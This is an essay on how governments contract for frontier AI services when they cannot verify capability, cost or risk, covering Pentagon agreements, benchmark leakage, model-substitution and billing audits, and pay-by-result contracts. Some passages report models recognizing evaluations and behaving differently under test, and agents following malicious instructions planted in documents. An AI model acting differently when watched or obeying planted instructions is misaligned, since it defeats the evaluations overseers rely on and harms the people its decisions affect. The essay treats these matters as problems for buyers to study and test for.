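# Long-term government contracts for frontier AI services when the buyer cannot verify capability or risk

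## What governments buy from AI companies and what they cannot see

Governments buy advanced AI as a service run by another organization, much as they buy cloud computing. The service uses a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, such as those from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The agency normally gets no copy of the model. Its staff or software send text, images or records to computers controlled by the vendor or a cloud company, which return answers. The vendor charges by the user, by the volume of text (measured in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one) or by a lump sum. AI companies release new models every few months and retire old ones, so an agency that signs a three-year contract will probably finish it on a model that did not exist when it signed.

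Governments buy more than access to a model. OpenAI offers them its most capable models in secure environments, custom models for national security on a limited basis, hands-on support and early information about future products. Anthropic committed to fine-tuning working prototypes on the US military's data, which means training an existing model further on material from the customer's own work. DefenseScoop reported that Google's offer to the Pentagon included its cloud Tensor Processing Units, AI chips that Google designs. Engineers, some of them the vendor's, then have to connect the model to the agency's databases, decide which staff may see which records, and rebuild daily procedures around the new tool. An agency that changes vendor has to pay for some of this work again.

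US federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of the US Congress. Officials told GAO that they had trouble finding data scientists who could judge vendors' proposals and that AI costs were hard to understand. Nextgov's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026) describes other difficulties, including writing requirements, testing continuously and working out the overall cost of adoption.

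### The forms a contract can take

Most US federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long rulebook on competition, pricing and audit, but agencies can also buy AI outside it. They can commission something custom or order from an established contract, and they can buy a service or a product. According to GAO, as quoted by FedScoop, agencies have "great latitude" in such choices.

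The military's preferred route is the *other transaction agreement*, which stands outside the regulation. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) explains that the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War) can use it to attract companies that might not otherwise work with the military. In March 2025 the secretary ordered officials to use these agreements before any other type of procurement, according to GovWin's *Trends in Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority, FY 2023-2025* (2026). Many of them pay for a prototype. If the prototype succeeds, the department can move to production through a second agreement or a standard contract, sometimes without a new competition. GAO counted over $16 billion in prototype agreements and $2 billion in production agreements in fiscal 2024. It also found that the department does not know to what extent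 prototypes led to production, because it does not track the standard contracts that followed from them. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, told vendors of AI tools for tracking missiles that production without a new competition was possible.

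Any federal agency can also order from the Multiple Award Schedule, a central price list run by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing office. Vendors agree on prices and terms once, and agencies then place orders. Mondaq's *When Commercial AI Meets Defense Data* names the schedule as one of the routes for AI sales. By July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was selling its Grok model to agencies through GSA. Government-wide prices can be very low. OpenAI now charges eligible governments no monthly fee per user, instead of the standard $15, and halves its usage charges, with no minimum commitment.

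An agency that wants several years of service without committing to them can buy one year and take *option years*, which are rights to buy further periods on terms set in the contract. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), a daily list of awards, lists a $22.8 million contract of this kind with Echelon Services, a small consulting firm. The firm was hired for one year, with three option periods, to support the agency that administers defense contracts, including help with AI applications. The agency could decide on each option period separately, and the firm had to be ready to serve in all of them. In June 2025 the agency exercised the second option and set aside $5.8 million for it.

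### The July 2025 agreements

The best-documented purchases of frontier AI are four prototype agreements with the Pentagon. On July 14, 2025, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI would each receive up to $200 million to develop "agentic AI workflows", chains of tasks that an AI system carries out with little step-by-step instruction (CDAO 2025). The agreements run for two years. The Pentagon awarded OpenAI's a month before the others, and the federal record first listed its end date as June 2026, which an amendment later changed to June 2027.

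The $200 million ceiling is a poor guide to how much money the Pentagon committed. The Department of War listing for OpenAI gives a value of $200 million but an obligation (a legal commitment of funds) of only $1,999,998 at signing. Anthropic's initial obligation was the same, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, a commercial copy of the federal procurement record. The matching entry for OpenAI, HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, still showed about $2 million when officials last changed it in March 2026. The other 99 percent covered possible later orders that the Pentagon had not promised to place. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* found that a $3.5 million deal for training Cyber Command on OpenAI's platform had paid the company about 75 percent more than the $200 million contract had. These contracts are other transaction agreements, which do not appear on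 USASpending.gov, the government's public spending site. That helps to explain why the larger figure was widely repeated without challenge.

In September 2026, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* gave more detail on what the companies had agreed to deliver, drawing on more than 400 pages obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The companies were to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They were also to provide access to their best language models, run tabletop exercises (discussion-based simulations of real situations), brief officials on model performance and comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. Google was to lead seminars on responsible use and inform the Pentagon about adversaries' AI tactics. All four companies agreed to forecast the risks of future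 models, including their own.

All four agreements include a provision for the Pentagon and the vendor to share information with each other. The Pentagon may give the companies briefings on missions and threats, its plans for adopting AI, and benchmark datasets, which are collections of test questions drawn from military uses. This should help a vendor build something useful, but a vendor that has the test questions can tune its model to them, so the Pentagon learns less from a good score. In return, the Pentagon mostly receives the vendor's own presentation of its performance, on cases that the vendor picks.

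Outsiders see even less; the government blacked out its descriptions of the deliverables that later amendments added, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that one February 2026 amendment has a heading on testing and refining OpenAI's "Mission Models" with nothing legible beneath it, and that the Pentagon later called an earlier text a draft, although its lawyer had confirmed it as final. Breaking Defense (2025) reported OpenAI's announcement that every use would have to comply with its usage policies. Limits of that kind later led to a split between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

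### Four things the buyer may not know

Economists speak of *information asymmetry* when one party to a contract knows something relevant that the other does not. The buyer's options depend on when the asymmetry arises. If the vendor knows before signing how good or how costly its system is, and the buyer does not, the problem is *adverse selection*. If the vendor takes actions after signing that the buyer cannot see, the problem is *moral hazard*. Even when both sides know a fact, they may be unable to prove it to a court or an arbitrator. A fact that they could prove there is *verifiable*, and only verifiable facts can support an enforceable promise.

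Before signing, a buyer cannot know how well an AI system will do the buyer's own work. The vendor knows more, from its own tests and other customers' complaints, but it has not seen the agency's files, so neither side knows the full answer. A buyer that cannot tell strong systems from weak ones will tend to offer a price that suits the average, which appeals most to vendors whose systems are worse than average. The Pentagon faced this risk in July 2025, when it offered the same contract ceiling to four companies with different models. It limited its potential loss from a bad choice by starting with about $2 million.

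People learn how capable a system is by seeing its good and bad answers every day, but its capability is still hard to prove. Every officer who worked with a prototype might agree that it had done nothing for military decision-making, and the Pentagon would still struggle to win a lawsuit based on that phrase. Unless the contract names a measure of capability, both sides will know how capable the system is but be unable to prove it in court.

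The buyer cannot observe the vendor's conduct after signing. A company can send some requests to a smaller, cheaper model, allow less computing time per answer, move its best engineers to another customer or put off security work. The buyer sees only the answers, which vary from day to day even without such changes. The 2025 agreements called for "iterative refinement" of the companies' models for military problems. This creates moral hazard because the Pentagon can count the seminars and briefings but cannot directly see how hard a company works on refinement, and under a fixed payment the company keeps whatever it saves on engineering.

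Government buyers are beginning to ask for more information about AI models. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that Pentagon guidance of October 2026 allows officials to request information about a model's training, evaluations and safeguards, and requires contractors to answer a written notice of a suspect output within 15 business days. That procedure starts only after someone notices a suspect output, so it would not reveal a quiet change of model if each answer still looked plausible. The contractor may not know about the change either, since many agencies buy through resellers and integrators. The guidance acknowledges that the available information will depend on a contractor's relationship with the model's developer, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), which draws on DefenseScoop's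 reporting.

A system's dangers are partly hidden from the buyer both before and after signing, and some are hidden from the vendor too. Before signing, the vendor holds the results of its internal safety tests. Afterwards, each new version can bring new hazards, which the vendor will usually find first. Even the vendor knows little about the risk of rare disasters, because a year without an accident is weak evidence that the yearly chance of one is small. The parties could not easily prove the size of a risk in court, even if they privately agreed on it. A court can much more easily establish that a vendor skipped a safety test it had promised.

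In *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub (2026) doubt that the Pentagon has the data it needs to monitor the performance of its AI systems or check them properly, because so many are proprietary. Some senators seem to share this concern. A bipartisan bill of October 2026 would direct the secretary of defense to create reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

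### Why the price comes without the cost

The government cannot see the vendor's costs before signing a contract, and usually cannot see them afterward. Under US law, a company that negotiates a large contract may have to certify its cost or pricing data to the government. The law makes exceptions where competition sets the price and where the government buys a commercial product or service, on the reasoning that the market already limits what the seller can charge. An AI subscription that businesses also buy easily fits the second exception.

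Other transaction agreements are less subject to the audit rules. Procurement records list both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements as "Exempt" under Cost Accounting Standards, the rules on how contractors assign their costs to government work. ExecutiveGov's summary of GAO's study of these agreements includes reduced oversight of contractor costs among their risks. Of the 18 weapons programs GAO reviewed, 10 were moving to standard contracts for production, and officials told GAO that such contracts can limit overpayment. Vendors competing for the missile-tracking work of September 2026 had to supply only a rough cost breakdown.

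The method of payment also affects what the government learns about a contractor's costs. On the day the Pentagon listed OpenAI's award, the Navy awarded a $467 million aircraft-testing contract on a cost-plus-fixed-fee basis. Under that contract, the Navy reimburses the contractor's expenses and adds a set fee, so it has to inspect the expenses. OpenAI's agreement is for a fixed amount, so once the price is set, the Pentagon has no accounting reason to ask what the work cost.

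Access to an AI company's accounts would give a government only limited help in judging the price. A developer trains a model once and then sells it to everyone, and no formula determines how much of the training cost to assign to one agency. The cost of answering an extra question is better defined, but it depends on chips, electricity and software that only the company can measure and that change during the contract. Many AI companies also earn most of their money from private customers, and might decline the sale rather than build an accounting system for one buyer. The Pentagon adopted its flexible agreements partly to keep such companies willing to do business with it.

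Competition among vendors is the usual substitute for knowing their costs, and it works when a contract is signed. It works less well afterward, because discounts as deep as OpenAI's to governments make today's price a poor guide to costs or future prices, and because competition weakens once an agency has built its work around one vendor's system.

### Promises over several years

Other terms concern what happens as a contract ages. *Commitment* is the ability to bind oneself to terms one will later want to change. The Pentagon committed to 1 percent of the ceiling in its OpenAI agreement and stayed free over the rest, so no careful company would hire engineers on the strength of the other 99 percent. *Renegotiation* means changing a signed contract by mutual agreement, as OpenAI and the Pentagon did when they extended the prototype agreement by a year.

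*Hold-up* requires a prior *relationship-specific investment*, which is spending that loses much of its value if the two parties stop dealing with each other. A prototype that Anthropic has fine-tuned on Pentagon data is such an investment, because the tuning does not carry over to a rival's model. Anthropic would be holding up the Pentagon if it demanded a much higher price at the production stage, when the Pentagon's alternative is to start again with another vendor. A rule that allows production without a new competition makes this easier. The buyer can also hold up the vendor. A vendor that has hired engineers with security clearances for one customer is in a weak position to refuse when that customer asks for a lower price.

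### A benefits agency with $56 million to spend

For example, a hypothetical agency reviews 2 million benefit files a year and wants a frontier AI system to help. It pays about $20 million for a build phase, in which engineers connect the model to its records and procedures, and then $12 million a year for three years of service. The total is about $56 million for 6 million files, or about $9.33 a file, of which $6 covers the yearly fee and the rest covers the build.

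The agency can measure the system's performance more easily than the Pentagon can, because a benefit file has a right answer more often than a military decision does. Otherwise it faces the same gaps in what it knows. If the system's error rate is one percentage point higher than the agency expected, 20,000 more files a year will be wrong. The agency cannot tell whether the vendor spends $1 or $5 per file to earn the $6 fee, whether the model it gets in the second year is as good as the one it tried before signing, or how likely the system is to expose claimants' records. It also pays the $20 million up front, so if it left after one year of service it would have spent $32 million on 2 million files, or $16 each.

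## Testing the system and tying payment to the results

The benefits agency cannot look inside the vendor's system, but it can count how many files the system gets right. A contract can use that count once both sides have agreed which files to score, who scores them and what result is a failure. Testing under these rules makes quality verifiable, because a record of 305 correct answers out of 360 is harder for a vendor to dispute than a judgment about whether its service has "enhanced decision making".

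The agency can test before it chooses a vendor, before it accepts the finished system, and while the service runs. This testing costs money, but vendors publish their own test scores for free, so the agency has to decide how far to trust those scores.

### Why published scores are weak evidence

AI companies usually announce a new model with its scores on public benchmarks, but the huge amount of text used to train the model can include a benchmark's own questions and answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives clear evidence that this happens. After only their initial training, models reproduced complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in their input. In the same study, frontier models scored much lower on 89 modified coding tasks, which had slightly different requirements or starting code, than on 89 familiar ones. Memorizing answers can raise a model's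 benchmark score without improving its work on the agency's files.

Faulty questions, by contrast, lower scores. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that it was dropping that leading coding benchmark. It had audited 27.6 percent of the tasks, a subset that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 percent of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. At least 16 percent of the whole benchmark was therefore faulty, while the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI also found that models had trained on the solutions. It told other researchers to switch to a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise* that about 30 percent of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. Because leaked solutions raise scores and broken tests lower them, a buyer cannot tell whether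 a published score is too high or too low.

Vendors also choose which results to publish. If a company gives a 90-question test to four versions of a model that would each average 90 percent in the long run, the highest of the four scores will average about 93 percent through luck alone. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking site, before it released Llama 4.

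Some models can also tell when someone is testing them, and a test result means little if the model behaves differently in ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for measuring this ability. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined a model's internal states and found signs of test recognition in about 26 percent of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16 percent of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1 percent of real conversations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was in a test.

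It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes what models do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behavior. It also cites one by Hua and colleagues, who deliberately trained a model to act differently when it recognized a test. For an agency that wants to know how often a system reads a benefit file correctly, I expect leaked questions to do more damage than test recognition. Recognition matters more for safety tests, where a model can pass by being careful only during the test.

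### Testing on the agency's own files

The agency can test vendors on closed files that they cannot get elsewhere. It already knows the right answers because caseworkers decided these files and the time for appeals has passed. It can remove the names from a few hundred of them and send the same files, with the same instructions, to every vendor that bids. It should record the exact model version and settings that each vendor used, since a vendor might bid with its most expensive settings and deliver something else. Once vendors have processed the files on their computers, the agency should not use them for a later test. The Pentagon should likewise not reuse any benchmark datasets that it shares under its 2025 agreements.

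A test of this kind gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. A system that gets 90 percent of 360 files right probably has a true accuracy between 87 and 93 percent, and halving that range would take four times as many files. If two bidders score 90 and 88, the agency has learned almost nothing about which is better and would do well to decide on price.

In a letter of July 6, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked the secretary of defense what internal testing the department does to compare the "accuracy and soundness" of different providers' models, and how it decides which model to use for a particular task. On May 1, 2026, the department had announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on its classified networks. Warren also asked why the department had chosen one of them, Reflection, which had not publicly released any AI model, and by what criteria. The department's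 announcement had cited as evidence of success that more than 1.3 million employees had written tens of millions of prompts in five months, but employees could use AI this much even if it often made errors.

A company with no released model has no public scores and no outside customers whose complaints a buyer could read. Choosing Reflection could still have been reasonable. If officials tried its unreleased model on their own tasks, they had better evidence than any public benchmark offers, and they may also have wanted to help a new supplier get started. Warren's questions bear on whether anyone ran such a test. The department now has eight suppliers on the same networks, so it is in an unusually good position to give several models the same work and score the answers.

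After the award, the finished system must pass an *acceptance test* before the buyer pays in full for the build. The test needs new files that were not used in the competition, because the winning vendor probably had some luck on the old ones. Its winning score will therefore tend to overstate its accuracy, for the same reason that the best of four equal versions scores 93 percent. The build can also introduce errors that the competition could not show. For example, a model that reads a complete file well will make mistakes if the new software fetches the wrong year's income record. The agency could hold back $5 million of its $20 million build payment until the system passes.

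Once the service is running, the agency receives about 500,000 answers a quarter. After they arrive, it can draw 360 at random and ask experienced caseworkers to decide those files again without seeing the system's answers. Neither the model nor the vendor can treat the scored files differently, because nobody knows which files will be scored until the work is done. This is the best protection against both a model that recognizes tests and a vendor that watches for them.

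The caseworkers who score the files also make mistakes. If they misjudge 5 percent of the files, the agency needs about 560 files to learn as much as it would from 360 scored perfectly. The mix of files also changes over time. Suppose the system gets 95 percent of simple files right and 70 percent of hard ones. If one file in five is hard, its accuracy is 90 percent. If a change in the law raises that to two in five, accuracy falls to 85 percent although the vendor has changed nothing. The contract should therefore require separate scores for simple and hard files, combined in fixed proportions.

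### Quiet changes to the model and the meter

Quality can fall during a contract without anyone intending it. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that its quality had declined. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays, a fault had repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and a new instruction to be brief had cut the score on one evaluation by 3 percent. At first, Anthropic could not reproduce the problems through its evaluations or its staff's own use. The company says it never intentionally degrades its models and that the changes did not affect customers who used its programming interface, as a government system probably would. Even so, a customer should not count on the vendor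 to report a decline, because the vendor's own tests can miss it.

A vendor may also swap in a cheaper model on purpose. The clearest signs of substitution come from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. The study tested 24 endpoints, each a point of access to a named model, at three of these services, and 45.83 percent failed a check of the model's identity. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 percent through Google's official service and about 37 percent through the resellers. The study left out documented channels such as Microsoft's cloud, and it is not evidence that the leading AI companies cheat their own customers. But it gives agencies that buy through an intermediary a reason to insist on a documented route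 back to the developer.

Detecting a swap from the text alone is hard. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell the output of full models from that of compressed copies, which are cheaper to run, and the classifiers did no better than chance. Asking models about themselves also helped little, since questions about their size or compression got reliable answers less than 5 percent of the time. A dishonest vendor could also recognize likely audit questions and send only those to the real model. Detection worked better when the vendor disclosed its model's *log probabilities*, the numerical likelihoods behind each word, but many vendors withhold these. The paper also suggests secure hardware that can certify which model is running, but this too depends on the vendor's cooperation.

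Later audits are cheaper and more sensitive. In *API-TAIL* (2026), researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies scored each reply by how surprising it would be if the advertised model had written it. Honest services use different settings, which shifts the scores of all replies together, so the method corrects for this shift before counting the replies that still look out of place. An audit took 200 requests and cost less than $0.16 in usage charges. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9 percent of the time. When a cheaper model answered one request in ten, the audit detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 test setups. In one setup, where the substitute was an older release of the same model, the audit never detected it, even with 400 requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that about 72 questions were enough to detect a compressed copy of a small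 model writing a tenth of the answers, but only if the questions were of the right kind.

These results do not apply directly to the agency. *API-TAIL* needs a copy of the advertised model for comparison, and the companies behind the leading frontier models do not release copies. An auditor whom the vendor trusts could do the comparison under a confidentiality agreement. Otherwise the agency has to rely on testing the accuracy of the answers, which is what it is paying for.

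Where the price depends on usage, the buyer also has to trust the vendor's token count. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) gives the example of a model that might produce the answer "Tangier, Morocco" as four tokens while the vendor bills for seven. The paper's audit estimates how many tokens the model would normally use for each text, compares that with the bill, and adds up the evidence across answers. It caught false counts within about 70 answers while keeping false accusations below 5 percent. But the auditor needs the model's token probabilities, so this audit too requires the vendor's cooperation.

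That dependence is a weakness, as Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Token Inflation* by attacking three token audits, including the one by Artola Velasco and colleagues. By overstating some counts and understating others, a vendor could inflate the total by 50.85 percent without triggering that audit, even when the customer could read all of the model's reasoning. Another audit, for services that hide the reasoning, missed average inflation of 1,469 percent, which would turn an honest $100 bill into about $1,569. Hoque and colleagues conclude that an audit needs evidence that the vendor does not control, such as certified hardware or a third party that reruns the same request.

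Meters can also go wrong by accident. In November 2026 OpenAI admitted that it had undercounted customers' use of its GPT-6.2 models. After the correction, customers reached their usage limits up to 40 percent faster, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over*. The error had favored customers, but they had no meter of their own to check OpenAI's count against.

The benefits agency avoids the token problem by paying a flat $12 million a year. But the flat fee gives the vendor a stronger incentive to serve a cheaper model, since it keeps every dollar it saves.

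### Paying by the result of a test

The agency can remove that temptation by making part of the fee depend on its quarterly test. Suppose the promised model gets 90 percent of files right and a cheaper one gets 85 percent. The agency wants to catch the cheaper model 90 percent of the time and wrongly accuse an honest vendor only 5 percent of the time. Standard formulas for comparing proportions put the required sample at about 360 files. An honest vendor would average 324 correct answers and a cheating one 306, and the agency fails the vendor if the count is 314 or lower.

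Now suppose that the cheaper model saves the vendor $250,000 a quarter, and that the vendor receives an extra sum, *B*, only if it passes. An honest vendor passes 95 percent of the time, so it can expect 0.95*B*. A cheating vendor passes 10 percent of the time, so it can expect 0.10*B* plus the $250,000 it saves. Being honest earns the vendor more if 0.85*B* is greater than $250,000, so *B* must be at least about $294,000, or about 10 percent of the $3 million quarterly fee. The other 90 percent can be a fixed payment.

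Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) proved the general rule behind this calculation in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, extending a 2023 result by Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Nir Rosenfeld. The smallest amount at risk that keeps a vendor honest equals the vendor's saving from cheating, divided by one minus the sum of the test's two error rates. In the example, these rates are 5 percent (an honest vendor fails) and 10 percent (a cheating vendor passes). The test with the lowest combined error rate therefore requires the least money at risk, and a poor test is still usable if the buyer puts more money at risk.

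The sum at risk must be larger if the agency scores fewer files. With 90 files and the same 5 percent rate of false accusations, the agency catches the cheaper model only 48 percent of the time, and the sum at risk has to be about $583,000. The table compares the 90-file test with the 360-file test and with a version in which the agency scores a second 360 files whenever the vendor fails, and withholds payment only if the vendor fails again.

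| Quarterly test | Chance of catching the cheaper model | Sum at risk | Honest vendor's average loss per quarter | Chance that an honest vendor loses at least one payment in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 files | 48% | $583,000 | $29,000 | 46% |
| 360 files | 90% | $294,000 | $15,000 | 46% |
| 360 files, and 360 more after a failure | 81% | $310,000 | $800 | 3% |

Under the 360-file test, an honest vendor has a 5 percent chance each quarter of wrongly losing $294,000, which averages about $59,000 a year. It will probably add that amount to its price, but the agency gets roughly the same amount back by keeping the money it wrongly withholds. The remaining cost comes from the uncertainty. A large AI company can absorb an undeserved loss of $294,000, but a small firm may not be able to, and would charge more to take the risk or not bid at all.

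The second round of scoring nearly removes this problem at little cost, because an honest vendor needs it only one quarter in 20. It resembles the adaptive contracts in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026), under which the buyer makes a cheap check first and pays for a closer look only if the first result calls for it. Inspection can still cost too much. In one of the paper's examples, the better model is worth $2 to the buyer and costs the vendor $1 to run, but the only way to confirm its use costs another $1, so the buyer gains nothing. The paper also shows why a buyer cannot avoid the expense by inspecting very rarely and attaching an enormous payment to each inspection. In theory, the cost of inspection shrinks to nothing as the payments grow, but no real buyer could credibly promise such payments. Capping the payments solves this theoretical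 problem.

#### What the simple version misses

If a vendor sends only one file in five to the cheaper model, accuracy falls only to 89 percent and the vendor saves $50,000. Its chance of failing the 360-file test rises from 5 to about 17 percent, which costs it about $34,000 on average, so it still profits from cheating. The second round of scoring makes such cheating more profitable, because the same leniency protects a vendor that cheats a little.

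Replacing the pass mark with a sliding payment closes this gap. The agency could add or subtract $60,000 for each percentage point by which measured accuracy is above or below 90. A vendor that uses the cheaper model for any of the files then loses more than it saves, because its payment falls as its accuracy does. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) also arrives at a payment that rises linearly with results, in a model where the vendor secretly chooses both which AI model to run and how many tokens to spend on each answer. The drawback is that payments vary by chance every quarter. With 360 files, an honest vendor's payment would typically swing by about $95,000 either way, and the agency would need to budget for the quarters when chance raises the payment.

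The gap between the two models matters more than the difficulty of the work. Saig and Einav's team calculated contracts for two sets of programming problems, and the easier set needed higher payments because the strong and weak models' pass rates were closer. In the example, if the cheaper model got 88 percent of files right instead of 85, the agency would need to score about 2,070 files a quarter to catch it as reliably. Anthropic's quality problems involved drops of roughly this size. The 360-file test would miss a fall from 90 to 87 percent about four times in ten.

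The $250,000 is also a guess, since the agency does not know the vendor's costs. Saig's 2024 paper handles this uncertainty by designing the contract around the most the buyer thinks the vendor could save by cheating. In tests on real models, this added only 1.7 to 15 percent to the cost, depending on what the buyer wanted to minimize. But those models were openly available, so their energy use could be estimated, and the agency has no such estimate for its vendor. If an honest vendor spends $5 on a file and a cheaper model would cost $1, cheating saves $2 million a quarter, and the sum at risk would have to be about $2.35 million, or 78 percent of the fee. The difference between the vendor's list prices for its large and small models would give the agency a much better estimate of the saving than a guess.

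The agency may decline an option year, and a vendor that expects this will treat the quarterly test differently. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that ordinary pay-by-result contracts can fail when the customer can stop at any time. If a contract pays only when every answer is correct, and the customer leaves after the first wrong answer, the vendor never gets paid, whichever model it runs, so it runs the cheaper one. Paying for each success fails when the customer leaves as soon as the job is done. In tests of AI agents on coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61 percent of the time at a cost of $27.03, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 50 percent of the time at $8.05, so a vendor that expects only one payment would rather keep trying with the older model.

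Their remedy is a running score that remains fair whenever the customer stops. In the agency's case, the score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.85/0.90, or about 0.94, for each correct file and by 0.15/0.10, or 1.5, for each wrong one, because the cheaper model is 1.5 times as likely to get a file wrong. A high score is evidence of cheating. If the agency withholds the payment only when the score is above 20 on the day it leaves, an honest vendor has at most a 5 percent chance of losing the payment, whatever day that is. This protection requires putting a larger sum at risk than a contract with a known end date does, and the sum grows with the length of the contract.

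All these contracts depend on the buyer having enough bargaining power to set the terms, as Velasevic and colleagues acknowledge. A federal agency with $12 million a year to spend may have that power over a reseller or a smaller AI company, but is less likely to have it over a company with billions of dollars in private revenue. The calculations also leave out reputation, which probably keeps the large vendors more honest than the results imply. I still think an agency should want a scored sample in the contract, because it costs little compared with the fee and catches both accidental and deliberate declines without requiring proof of the vendor's intent.

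### Testing for danger

A sample that measures accuracy well reveals very little about rare disasters. If none of 360 scored files exposes a claimant's private records, the agency can be 95 percent confident only that exposure happens in fewer than about 0.8 percent of files. At 2 million files a year, that limit still allows more than 16,000 exposures. The agency could not afford a sample large enough to tie payment to rare, severe harms. The usual advice is to tie less of the payment to what the buyer can measure, so that vendors do not neglect the rest.

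Specialized government evaluators can test for some of these dangers directly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, examines models for threats to national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some of its work is also relevant to ordinary agencies. In September 2025 it reported that AI agents running on the Chinese company DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were processing. A claimant could attack a benefits system the same way by uploading a document with hidden instructions to approve the claim.

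The UK AI Security Institute does similar work, and its 2026 tests of hacking ability show how quickly a safety review can go out of date. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended practice network. By December 1, the institute had reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that two OpenAI models broke into its most difficult simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The median cost with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The conditions favored the attackers, since the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But an agency that signed a three-year contract in April, after reading the best safety evidence available,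 would still have had 28 months left on the contract when that evidence went out of date.

These institutes test the general model, usually with the developer's cooperation, but not the agency's installation, with its own records and staff permissions. The agency needs to test that itself, for example by running the system on 300 dummy files with planted instructions. If the system follows none of the instructions, the agency can be fairly confident that those kinds of attack succeed less than 1 percent of the time, but a determined fraudster will look for another kind.

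The contract can then require conduct that a court could verify. Before a new version handles real claims, the vendor would have to submit it to one of the institutes, give the agency the results, and let the agency repeat the dummy-file exercise. The General Services Administration has sought the right to assess vendors' systems itself, which matters most when a vendor replaces the model partway through a contract. Paying a bonus for a clean safety result would be a mistake, because the vendor runs many of the tests itself and would then have a financial reason not to look hard for problems.

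## Choosing between a fixed price and shared costs

The agency's quarterly test protects the accuracy of the service, but the agency still has to decide how its payments should depend on the vendor's costs. Under a *fixed price*, it pays an agreed sum whatever the work costs, so the vendor keeps any savings and bears any overruns. Under *cost reimbursement*, it pays the vendor's actual expenses, usually with a fee on top, so the vendor has little reason to economize. The parties can also split savings and overruns. The vendor's share of each dollar saved or overspent is the *power* of the incentive scheme, which is 100 percent under a fixed price and zero under full reimbursement.

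If the agency knew the vendor's costs, it could fix the price just above them. Because it doesn't, a fixed price high enough to attract a vendor that finds the work hard will make the agency overpay one that finds it easy. Reimbursing the vendor's costs avoids the overpayment but removes the vendor's reason to work efficiently. Laffont and Tirole worked out the best compromise in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (1986) and extended it to many other problems of public contracting in *A Theory of Incentives in Procurement and Regulation* (1993).

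### Laffont and Tirole's model

The cost that appears in the vendor's accounts is

C = b − e

where b is the vendor's underlying cost of doing the job. It depends, for example, on how much software the vendor can reuse from earlier projects. The vendor knows b before signing and the agency does not, which is adverse selection. The other term, e, is the vendor's effort to bring the cost down, measured in the dollars it saves. The agency cannot see effort, which adds moral hazard. It can read the total in the accounts, but it cannot tell whether a low total came from an easy job or from hard work.

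Effort costs the vendor ψ(e), which does not appear in its accounts. For an AI company, this might be the profit it gives up by taking its best engineers off another customer's project. Each further dollar of savings is harder to achieve than the last, so ψ rises more and more steeply. The agency reimburses C and also pays a fee, t, which leaves the vendor a profit of U = t − ψ(e).

Each dollar of public money costs society 1 + λ dollars, because taxes discourage some work and investment. Rasmusen (2003), in *notes on procurement*, cites an estimate by Hausman and Poterba that λ is about 0.30 in the United States. If the finished system is worth S to the public, and the government counts the vendor's profit as part of society's gain, the total gain is

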